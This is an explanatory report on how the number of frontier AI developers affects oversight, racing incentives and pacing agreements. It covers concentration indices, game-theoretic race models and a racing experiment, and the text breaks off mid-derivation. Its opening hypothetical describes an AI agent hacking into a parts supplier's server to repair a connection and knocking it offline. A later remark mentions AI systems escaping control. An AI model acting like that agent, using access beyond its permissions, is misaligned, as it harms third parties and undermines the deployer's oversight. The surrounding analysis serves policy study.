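# How the number of developers and deployers affects coordinated oversight of frontier AI

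## Who builds, deploys and oversees frontier AI, and how many there are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Private companies, most of them in the United States and China, train these models and sell access to them directly or through cloud providers. Other organisations build the models into their products and work, and a few outside testers and public bodies check the models and the companies behind them. No single organisation controls or sees the whole process from training to use.

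That division of authority could help or hinder the parties' joint efforts to keep the technology safe. With more developers, an agreement needs more signatures and more parties could break it. But more outsiders can catch one company's mistake, and customers have alternatives when a company has to switch its model off. Which effect is stronger depends on what the parties are trying to do and how many of them there are. Reasonable ways of counting developers give totals from three to about twenty.

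### Roles and tasks

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model that can operate a computer by itself. An independent group tests the model's hacking skill for two weeks before the company releases it. A cloud company hosts the model and sells access to a logistics firm, which builds an agent (a program in which the model takes actions step by step rather than only answering questions) to maintain its booking software. The agent finds a broken connection, hacks into a parts supplier's server to repair it, and knocks the server offline.

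| Role | What it does | What it knows about the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day | How it trained the model, and how the model behaved in earlier tests |
| Intermediary | Hosts the model or routes requests to it | Which account sent requests, and when |
| Deployer | Puts the model to use in its own product or work | The agent's instructions, permissions and logs |
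| Outside evaluator | Tests the model, or examines the developer's safety practice, from outside the company | What the model could do under test conditions before release |
| Public body | Sets and enforces rules | Whatever the others report |
| Third party | Suffers the harm without having chosen the model | That its server is down |

The supplier has the strongest reason to find out what happened and the least information with which to do it.

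One company can fill several of these roles. Google trains models, rents out computing power and sells products that run on its own models. A developer that uses its model in-house is also a deployer. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that such internal use can hinder transparency and create risks that governments find hard to manage. The roles also carry different legal duties, so a company that changes roles may have different obligations even if its model stays the same.

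Oversight, monitoring and incident response each involve more than one of these roles. Oversight means setting safety requirements for developers and deployers and checking that they meet them. Monitoring means watching models and their use for signs of danger, before and after release. Incident response means finding, containing, reporting and learning from a harmful or unauthorised event. In the invented case, a rule against giving agents passwords to outside systems is part of oversight, and an alarm that sounds when an agent scans a stranger's network is part of monitoring. Incident response includes cutting the agent off, warning the supplier and looking for other agents that behave the same way. The deployer can stop this agent in a minute, but only the developer can retrain the model, and only the developer or the intermediary can search for the same pattern across many customers.

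### Coordination problems and cooperation problems

When several companies share one of these tasks, they can fail for two different reasons. One is a coordination problem, in which everyone wants the same outcome but needs a shared plan to reach it. For example, two developers that want to exchange incident reports must each pick a reporting format. The payoffs below are invented, with developer A's first and developer B's second.

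| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once both developers use format 1, neither gains by leaving it, so the plan needs no enforcement. But if both start with format 2, a developer's payoff falls from 2 to 0 if it switches alone, so both keep using the worse format until someone arranges for them to switch together.

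In a cooperation problem, each party gains by breaking the plan. For example, the same two developers might each have to decide whether to test a finished model for another month or release it now.

| | B tests for a month | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for a month** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases now** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by testing. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by testing. A therefore does better by releasing in either case, and so does B, so both release and get 2 when they could have had 3 by testing. A published plan would not change this, because both developers already know that joint testing would be better. They need a way to detect and penalize early release. In this table, any penalty larger than 1 removes the gain from releasing early.

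A coordination problem takes more work to solve when more companies are involved. If every pair of developers sets up its own channel for incident reports, three developers need 3 channels, six need 15 and ten need 45. With a common format and a shared clearing house, each developer needs only one connection. Adding companies to a cooperation problem changes their incentives and how much each spends on safety, and a clearing house cannot fix that. Much safety work involves both kinds of problem. Companies that share warnings about attacks need to coordinate on a common format, but each may prefer to receive warnings without sending any.

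### Measuring concentration

The simplest way to count developers is to list them, but a list gives a company with half the market the same weight as one with a hundredth. Economists usually turn to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single firm with the whole market gives an index of 100² = 10,000. With n equal firms the index is n × (100/n)², or 10,000/n, so three equal firms give 3,333, six give 1,667 and ten give 1,000. Unequal shares raise the index. Three firms with 70, 20 and 10 percent of the market give 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400. Dividing 10,000 by 5,400 gives 1.9, the number of equal firms that would produce the same index.

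The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which share merger review, treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. This threshold comes from their 2023 guidelines, which Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still uses as the working text for the third quarter of 2026. The agencies presume a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. A summary on the legal-news site JD Supra equates this with a market of six or fewer similar firms, but a merger between two of seven equal firms would also meet the test, since it would raise the index from 1,429 to 1,837.

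Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, placed the layers of the AI industry, from mined minerals to finished models, on this scale. The results for the layers nearest the user are below.

| What the shares measure | HHI | Number of equal shares giving the same value |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models on one routing platform, 20 July 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Developers of frontier models, 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
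| Cloud infrastructure revenue, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Home countries of frontier-model developers, January to July 2026 | about 5,539 | 1.8 |

All three company-level figures are below 1,800, and Akimitsu concludes that the model layer is the least concentrated part of the industry. However, each figure has large gaps.

The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes customers' requests to many different models. The largest provider there had 19 percent of use, and every other provider had less than 16 percent. The figure excludes companies that buy access directly from a developer. It also excludes use of ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million users according to *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026). An index of all use, or of all revenue, might be far higher.

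The figure for developers, 490, seems to rest on counts of released models, which Akimitsu took from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The database lists 164 frontier models for 2025. If each counts once, a minor update counts as much as a flagship model, and a company with ten middling models counts ten times as much as a company with one excellent model. The figure is therefore fair evidence that many organisations can train a respectable model, but weak evidence about how many can train the best one.

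For cloud companies, the shares are shares of revenue, and the three largest companies receive 63 percent. Akimitsu uses revenue as a stand-in for installed computing power. This measure excludes developers' private data centres, which earn no cloud revenue, and includes revenue from customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The index is also slightly too low by design wherever a source groups small firms together, because Akimitsu does not square their combined share.

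The market is much more concentrated further up the supply chain. One company supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips on which models train and run. Advanced chip packaging has a concentration score of 8,100, and a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Developers that compete hard with each other therefore depend on the same few suppliers, which matters for any argument that treats the developers as independent.

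A more basic problem is that the HHI measures concentration for merger review, where the concern is high prices. Because the index squares market shares, small firms barely affect it. A developer with 1 percent of the market adds one point, but it may matter as much to oversight as the market leader if its model can help someone write dangerous malware.

### The companies at the very frontier

Only a handful of developers build the most capable models. Goldstein and Salib count three or perhaps three and a half players, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and "maybe xAI". *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten firms in the United States. With equal shares, the HHI would be 3,333 for three firms, 2,000 for five and 1,000 for ten. A count of three therefore puts the industry far above the 1,800 threshold, while a count of five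 to ten puts it anywhere from just above the threshold to well below it. CNAS sides with the smaller count and finds "meaningful concentration" among model developers, while Akimitsu sees healthy competition. They differ mostly because they define the industry differently.

Goldstein and Salib explain why a few leading developers can coexist with many followers. Training the best model of the day is very expensive. GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $100 million, and they cite speculation that GPT-5 cost closer to $1 billion. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly as methods improve. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that it halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $100 million model costs $12.5 million two years later. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million in late 2024, with performance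 well above GPT-4's. Critics reply that this figure excludes the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this but think it changes little, since OpenAI also had research costs and others can now use DeepSeek's methods.

If they are right, many developers should stay near the frontier but few should be exactly at it. Their essay is about prices and innovation, so they count near-frontier models as real competition for the leaders. For safety, which developers to count depends on the danger. A new and harmful capability will usually appear first at the few leading companies, so any rule about its first appearance concerns only them. Six months later, the many developers near the frontier will have the capability too, and rules about it will concern them as well.

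Lawmakers face the same boundary problem when they decide whom a rule covers. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that around the same time OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. They would instead base coverage on the company, using a measure such as annual spending on AI research or computing power. With a model threshold, the number of covered parties can swing whenever training methods change. A company threshold is steadier, but it could miss a small developer that builds a strong model while spending little.

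### Part-owned rivals

Even an agreed list of companies would make them look more separate than they are, because cloud and chip companies have invested in the developers. Goldstein and Salib mention Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and cite a February 2026 report that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank joined a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI. CNAS adds vertical integration, in which one company owns several layers of the industry, and circular financing, in which an investor's money comes back to it as payment for its chips or cloud services. Both may make the industry more concentrated than market shares suggest.

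The effect of one company's stake in a rival depends on the stake's size and the rights that come with it. Suppose two rivals each hold 20 percent of a market, and the first buys a quarter of the second with no say in how it is run. Whenever the first company wins a sale from the second, it loses a quarter of the profit the second would have made, so it competes a little less hard. In the standard model in which firms choose how much to produce, economists adjust the HHI for this by adding the stake times the two shares, which here is 0.25 × 20 × 20 = 100 points. A full merger of the same two firms would add 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 points.

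By that calculation, a minority stake leaves most of the rivalry in place. This fits Goldstein and Salib's remark that the big investors do not own or control the developers outright and that Microsoft and OpenAI fight as often as they collaborate. The larger concern for oversight may be a conflict of interest that no version of the index measures. A cloud company is well placed to spot misuse of a model and cut off access in an emergency, but if it also owns part of the developer, it has a financial reason to hesitate.

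### Chinese developers, open weights and a moving lead

China's place in the count depends on the measure. Of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. Chinese models also drew about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. But Epoch AI, using data that run to about the end of 2025, found that every model to hold the lead since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and always by at least four. An agreement among the companies that held the lead in those years would have missed at least 96 of the 164 models in the 2025 sample, including the 79 from China and 17 from other countries.

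Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run the model. The chain of roles described above then no longer applies, because there may be no intermediary to monitor the traffic, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, a level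 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

An average over many skills can understate or exaggerate a dangerous one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months, longer than the four-month headline figure. That gives defenders somewhat more time, at least for now. The four-month figure also suggests that the seven-month gap between the two countries is out of date, since the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's table are Chinese.

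The top-ranked model changes often. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's fuller count, which shows 17 changes in the top place since February 2024 and a median stay of about seven weeks. A rule for "the leading model" would therefore apply to a different model about seven times a year.

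Some of that turnover is noise. The count tracks models, so it may rise when a developer replaces its own leading model. The scores are also close together relative to their uncertainty. In the table behind Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.00, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks above GPT-5.4 in one edition of Epoch AI's scores and below it in another. It therefore seems safer to refer to a leading group than to name a single leader.

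For joint safety work, the useful number is therefore how many companies could reach a given capability within a given time. A six-week delay for extra testing concerns the three or four developers in the leading group, because hardly anyone else could overtake them before it ended. If the delay lasted six months and the lag stayed as it was in 2026, the main open-weight developers would catch up to the level at which the leaders stopped. The parties would then include several companies in China and an unknown number of people who had downloaded a model.

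## How the number of competing developers affects speed and safety effort

When several developers could reach the same capability within months of one another, each has a reason to hurry that a lone developer would not have. They are in a race: each chooses its speed to improve its chance of leading, given what the others do. The argument that more developers make a race more dangerous starts from four premises: being first brings an advantage, safety work slows development, a catastrophe would harm everyone, and no developer can impose limits on its rivals.

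The first premise seems weak at today's frontier, where the top model keeps its place for a median of about seven weeks. A lead that short cannot be worth much by itself. Theorists of AI races therefore treat the prize as a future AI so capable that whoever builds it first may stay ahead for a long time. The second premise is easier to observe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less careful competitors. Some safety work surely helps sales, because customers want a model that does what they ask. The premise therefore applies to precautions that customers do not pay for.

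The third premise matters because a developer that causes a disaster bears only part of the damage. The risk that a developer's speed creates for others is called the hazard externality, and a purely self-interested developer ignores it. On the fourth premise, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how well these work over the long term. A developer that slows down alone also reduces the danger much less than a rule that applied to all developers would.

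All four premises can hold with only two developers, and none of them implies that five would be worse. An argument that the number matters must also explain why more rivals would lead developers to take less care. Three formal models provide different explanations.

### The leader's shrinking margin

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a simple model that later papers on AI races build on. In the model, n developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions makes a developer less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

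A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when a developer does not mind who wins, to 1, when it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more ability outweighs dropping precautions in determining who wins. If μ is 10, a developer that drops every precaution gains one point, while capabilities typically differ by several points. If μ is 0.5, dropping precautions can decide the race.

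Armstrong and his co-authors look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. In their simplest case, no developer knows how capable any developer is, including itself. Suppose all developers use the same safety level s, and then one lowers its level by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, because the AI works with probability s and e is the difference between the two successes. The gain is therefore εse/μ.
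- Its own AI becomes more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The cost is therefore ε/n.

Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. Otherwise every developer chooses complete safety. The number of developers enters this formula only through the cost. With more rivals, a developer is less likely to be the one whose shortcuts matter, so it has less reason to avoid them.

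When everyone knows everyone's capability, the mechanism is different, and only the two most capable developers matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives the runner-up an expected value of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ is no larger than s(1 − e), which holds for s up to Δ/e. The leader sets its safety at that limit, which is its lead divided by enmity.

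That lead shrinks as the number of developers grows. If the capabilities of n developers fall at random between 0 and μ, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range with two developers, a quarter with three and a sixth with five. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster for e = 1 and μ = 1.

| Developers | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
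|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Adding developers can lower the risk of disaster when each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals', which may be the case closest to real companies. A developer with capability x chooses safety x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so only weak developers choose less than the maximum. For e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the probability of disaster still rises with the number of developers, from 56 percent with two to 63 percent with three and 72 percent with five. But for μ = 5, it falls from 3.0 percent to 1.6 and then 1.3 percent. With more developers, a weak one is less likely to come first, and when capability matters this much, that outweighs the extra competitive pressure to reduce safety.

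The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether skill or haste decides the race, which nobody has measured for frontier AI. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so five careless developers pose no more risk than one equally careless developer. This seems to understate the risk if an AI system that comes third can also escape control.

### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers that divide a budget of money and computing power between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a developer's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a system that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Spending more on safety lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom, but slows the developer down.

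Their main result on the number of developers is that fragmentation, in which more developers share the same total resources, leads each to devote a larger share of its resources to speed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the industry has 120 units of computing power. If two developers each use half of theirs for speed, 60 units go to speed and 60 to safety. If four developers share the same 120 units and each uses 70 percent for speed, 84 go to speed and 36 to safety. AGI then arrives sooner, and the chance of doom once someone reaches it is higher.

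The model also has a critical number of developers, below which a developer expects to gain from achieving AGI. With more developers than that, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but developers race for it anyway. An example, again with invented numbers, shows why racing can still be rational. The winner of the race gets 100 if all goes well, a catastrophe costs every developer 200, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever builds the AI.

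| What happens | Expected value to one developer |
|---|---|
| It wins the race | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 |
| A rival wins the race | −0.4 × 200 = −80 |
| Nobody builds AGI | 0 |

Every developer would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it, a developer enters the race because a payoff of −20 is better than −80. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe hits companies whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. The school connects this reasoning to executives who warn publicly about AI while spending billions to build it.

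More resources per developer always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the chance of doom when there are fewer developers than the critical number and increase it when there are more. With few developers, each may put some of the extra resources into safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small group of developers less safe.

In the example, a worse catastrophe would not discourage any developer. If the harm to each developer rises from 200 to 2,000, winning is worth −740 and losing to a rival is worth −800, so the difference is still 60. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports the same result for the timing of deployment. The catastrophe lowers each player's payoff by the same amount whatever that player does, so its size does not affect the decision.

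But the cancellation depends on the chance of catastrophe being 40 percent whoever wins. Suppose a developer that hurries to win raises the chance to 45 percent, while it stays at 40 percent if a rival wins. With a loss of 2,000, winning is worth 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 2,000 = −845, which is worse than the −800 from staying out. With a loss of 200, winning is worth −35, which is better than the −80 from staying out, so the developer still races. A large enough potential loss can therefore restrain a developer, but only if the developer believes that its own speed affects the chance of catastrophe. How large each developer believes that effect is depends on how many others there are.

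### The hurdle for one more month of delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) builds that dependence into a model of speed. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

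Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A hazard of 0.12 corresponds to about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. A slower takeoff lowers the hazard by giving safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but raises it by exposing the world to dangerous systems for more months. In Gan's calibration, the effect of learning is larger. Without learning, delay would only add exposure, and neither racing developers nor an industry acting together would slow down.

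The value of a month, V, is how much cumulative hazard one more month of delay removes. If V is 1 percent a month, the extra month lowers the hazard by 0.01. To find when a developer accepts that month of delay, suppose N identical developers move at the same pace and one speeds up just enough to finish a month earlier.

First comes the cost. Gan assumes that each developer's models carry 1/N of the industry's danger, so total hazard rises by V/N.

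In return, the developer receives its earnings a month sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate r, and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize Π. Every developer that survives has a business worth B whether or not it wins, so with an equal 1/N chance of the prize, its stake is Π/N + B. One month of lead raises the chance of winning by about κ(N − 1)/N², where κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds. Multiplying by Π and dividing by the stake gives a proportional gain of κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to earn.

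In equilibrium the cost equals the two gains:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

and multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle, the least hazard that another month of delay must remove for a developer to accept it. A common rule that binds every developer has a hurdle of only r, because it delays everyone equally, which leaves each developer's chance of the prize unchanged, and because it accounts for all of the hazard. The racing hurdle exceeds r by (N − 1)r from the hazard externality plus κ(N − 1)π from the contest.

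Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and the prize at three times B. For two developers, π is 3/5, so the hurdle is 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 5.0 percent a month. For three, π is 1/2 and the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.3 percent. For four, π is 3/7 and the hurdle is 1.0 + 9.6 = 10.6 percent. The next table compares these hurdles with the outcomes Gan calculates. It also includes the gain from finishing a month earlier and the hurdle for five developers, worked out from the same formula.

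| Developers | One developer's gain from finishing a month earlier | Share of the added hazard it counts | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 1/2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 1/3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 1/4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 1/5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

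With four or five developers, all computing power not used for safety goes to capability research, so adding the fifth developer has no further effect. A common rule chosen to maximise the developers' joint earnings would put only 0.06 percent of computing power into capability research. The takeoff period would then last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 percent. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, capability research would get 7.7 percent of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

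These figures follow from scenario assumptions, and Gan states that they are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half of their computing power on research. The row for three developers is therefore an input, and the model calculates how the results differ from that row when the number of developers changes.

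The assumed probability of catastrophe is the most contestable input. When Gan repeats the exercise with a probability of 25 percent for three racing developers, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of only 5 to 10 percent, although they do not assume a fast takeoff. If the probability is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed research share, because discounting and the hazard externality alone already push developers beyond it. Companies would then still move faster than a common rule allows, but not because of a prize for the leader.

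Gan also treats the prize and the externality separately, which shows how much the argument depends on each premise. The four combinations for three developers are as follows.

| | Each developer counts a third of the hazard it adds | Each developer counts all of the hazard it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **A head start helps win the prize** | hurdle 8.3, catastrophe 75% | hurdle 2.75, catastrophe 33% |
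| **The prize ignores who is first** | hurdle 0.75, catastrophe 12% | hurdle 0.25, catastrophe 6% |

The contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap between 75 and 6 percent if it is removed first, but only 39 percent if the externality is removed first. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that counts a third of the hazard behaves as if every private gain from speed were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap in the main case and 44 percent in the milder one. The abstract's "over ninety percent" is the most favourable of several defensible figures.

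How hard developers race also depends on factors other than their number. If a head start counted for half as much, the probability of catastrophe with three developers would be 49 percent, slightly below the 53 percent for two developers when a head start counts in full. A market where customers switch easily to a later, better model could therefore be as safe as a market with one fewer developer where customers switch less easily.

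Developers in Gan's model cannot choose their safety effort, so the model is less useful for showing how their number affects it. When Gan doubles every developer's safety share to 10 percent, speed becomes less dangerous, and developers respond by raising capability research from 50 to 59 percent of computing power. As a result, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 67.5 percent.

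### Whether an extra developer brings danger of its own

In the second column of Gan's table, a developer's gain from an extra month of speed barely changes as the number of developers rises from two to five. The hurdle rises mostly because the share of the hazard that a developer counts falls from a half to a fifth. Armstrong and his co-authors have the same mechanism in their simplest case, where a developer's shortcuts matter to it only if it wins.

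That puts a lot of weight on how danger divides among developers. Gan's main version holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given pace, so when a fourth developer enters, the models of the other three each become less dangerous. It is hard to see why they would. A model that might escape control does not become tamer because another company has trained one too. Gan adopts this version to isolate the effect on incentives and also works out the alternative, in which each developer brings a fixed amount of hazard, set at a third of the industry's total in the three-developer case. The hurdle then becomes

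V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB).

Putting the same values into both formulas gives these hurdles, in percent a month.

| Developers | Total hazard fixed | Hazard per developer fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

In the right-hand column, the pressure peaks at three developers and then eases, because each additional rival reduces everyone's chance of the prize. Five developers have the same hurdle as two, so they can settle at the same pace. But at that pace, five developers create two and a half times the cumulative hazard of two. If two developers had a cumulative hazard of 0.7, or a 50 percent probability of catastrophe, five would have 1.75, or 83 percent. Gan finds that total risk rises with every added developer from one to five in the calibrated cases, but treats this as a numerical result that could fail to hold under other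 assumptions.

More developers still mean more danger in the second version, but not because competition makes each company more reckless, as it does in the first. Companies may become slightly more careful as rivals arrive, but there are more places where something can go wrong. The second version seems more realistic for accidents inside a developer's own systems. It would be less convincing if all the developers shared one flaw in their methods, since another company with the same flaw might add little danger.

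*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by a co-author of the budget model, reached an even more favourable result. It models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens the survival of all of them if it exceeds an unknown threshold. The danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more makes the outcome less reckless. Everyone ends up at the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines whether a given level can last. Polborn contrasts this with other externality problems. The step from one developer to two may therefore matter more than the step from three to four. In all these models a single developer has nobody to race against, but their predictions for larger numbers differ.

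### When being first stops paying

The first premise can also fail. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compared short races with long ones. In each round of its model, a developer either works safely or works faster but unsafely, risking a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers receive a small benefit every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Simulated developers then copy whichever strategies earn the most.

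When the finish is near, the final prize matters most to developers. Suppose there are two developers and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. Both are better off if they all work safely once the probability of a setback exceeds 33 percent, but they adopt safe work only once it exceeds 78 percent. Between those values, they work unsafely and all end up worse off. With more than two developers, the upper threshold rises until developers no longer adopt safe work on their own at any level of risk, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that cuts corners and so wins the race.

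If the finish is far away, the steady benefits matter more than the prize, and safe developers usually prevail. In a middle range of risk, they are more cautious than is best for the developers' own average payoff, and extra competitors also widen that range. So in this model, a large number of rivals leads to recklessness only when they believe the decisive prize is close.

Publication could remove the reward for speed even when the finish is near. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings, so they all work from the same frontier. A developer that does more research advances its rivals as much as itself, so it cannot get ahead and the contest disappears. The hazard externality also disappears, because each contribution changes the shared danger and the shared arrival date in the same proportion. The hurdle falls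 to r for any number of developers, as it does under a common rule.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this. First, a developer that publishes after a delay keeps its head start until then, so part of the contest remains. With κ at 0.075, a four-month lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 1.35. The best closed models led the best open-weight models by about four months in early 2026. Second, developers keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Third, published findings reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. Releasing a model's weights is also a smaller step than the one Gan describes, because it need not reveal how the developer trained the model.

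### An experiment on falling behind

Evidence on how people behave in such a race is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company one step forward and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in each round. Players earned 2 each if both chose Unsafe and 1 each if both chose Safe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. Whoever had gone furthest received a prize of 100, which the players split if they tied.

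Playing Unsafe risked a setback, in which a player who had won or tied lost everything. The probability of a setback grew with the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. In a nine-round race with the 90 percent maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe would each have an expected payoff of (50 + 18) × 0.1 = 6.8, while two who always chose Safe would each get 59.

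Participants often chose Unsafe even then. The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses. Participants did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

The title's claim comes from later exploratory analyses, in which Fernández Domingos and Han used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of a player's choice. For a player who was tied in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002).

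The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048). This association was not significant by the usual standard when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis (p = 0.113), and it disappeared after a player's own Unsafe move. The data fit the idea that players copy a rival's risk-taking better than the idea that only players who are behind cut corners. The researchers caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

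Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment gives no direct evidence on how the number of competitors affects safety. It also left out harm to others, because the setback hit only the player who took the risk. Copying could still make the number of competitors matter. If each rival independently chose Unsafe 30 percent of the time, a player with one rival would see an Unsafe move in 30 percent of rounds, and a player with four rivals would see at least one in 76 percent. It would take an experiment with larger groups to find out whether people would then copy the most careless rival or the typical one.

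## Whether several developers can agree to slow down and keep the agreement

If racing leaves every developer worse off, the developers have a reason to agree on pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Unless a government enforces it, a pacing agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each developer does better by keeping it than by breaking it, given how the others would respond.

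### What a cheat gains and loses

Economists usually introduce the problem with a case about prices. N firms agree to charge a high price and share a profit of 1 in each period, so each receives 1/N. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole 1 once. Cooperation then ends, and competition drives every firm's profit to zero from then on. Let δ be the weight a firm puts on next period's profit compared with this period's. Keeping the agreement is worth

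(1/N)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(N(1 − δ))

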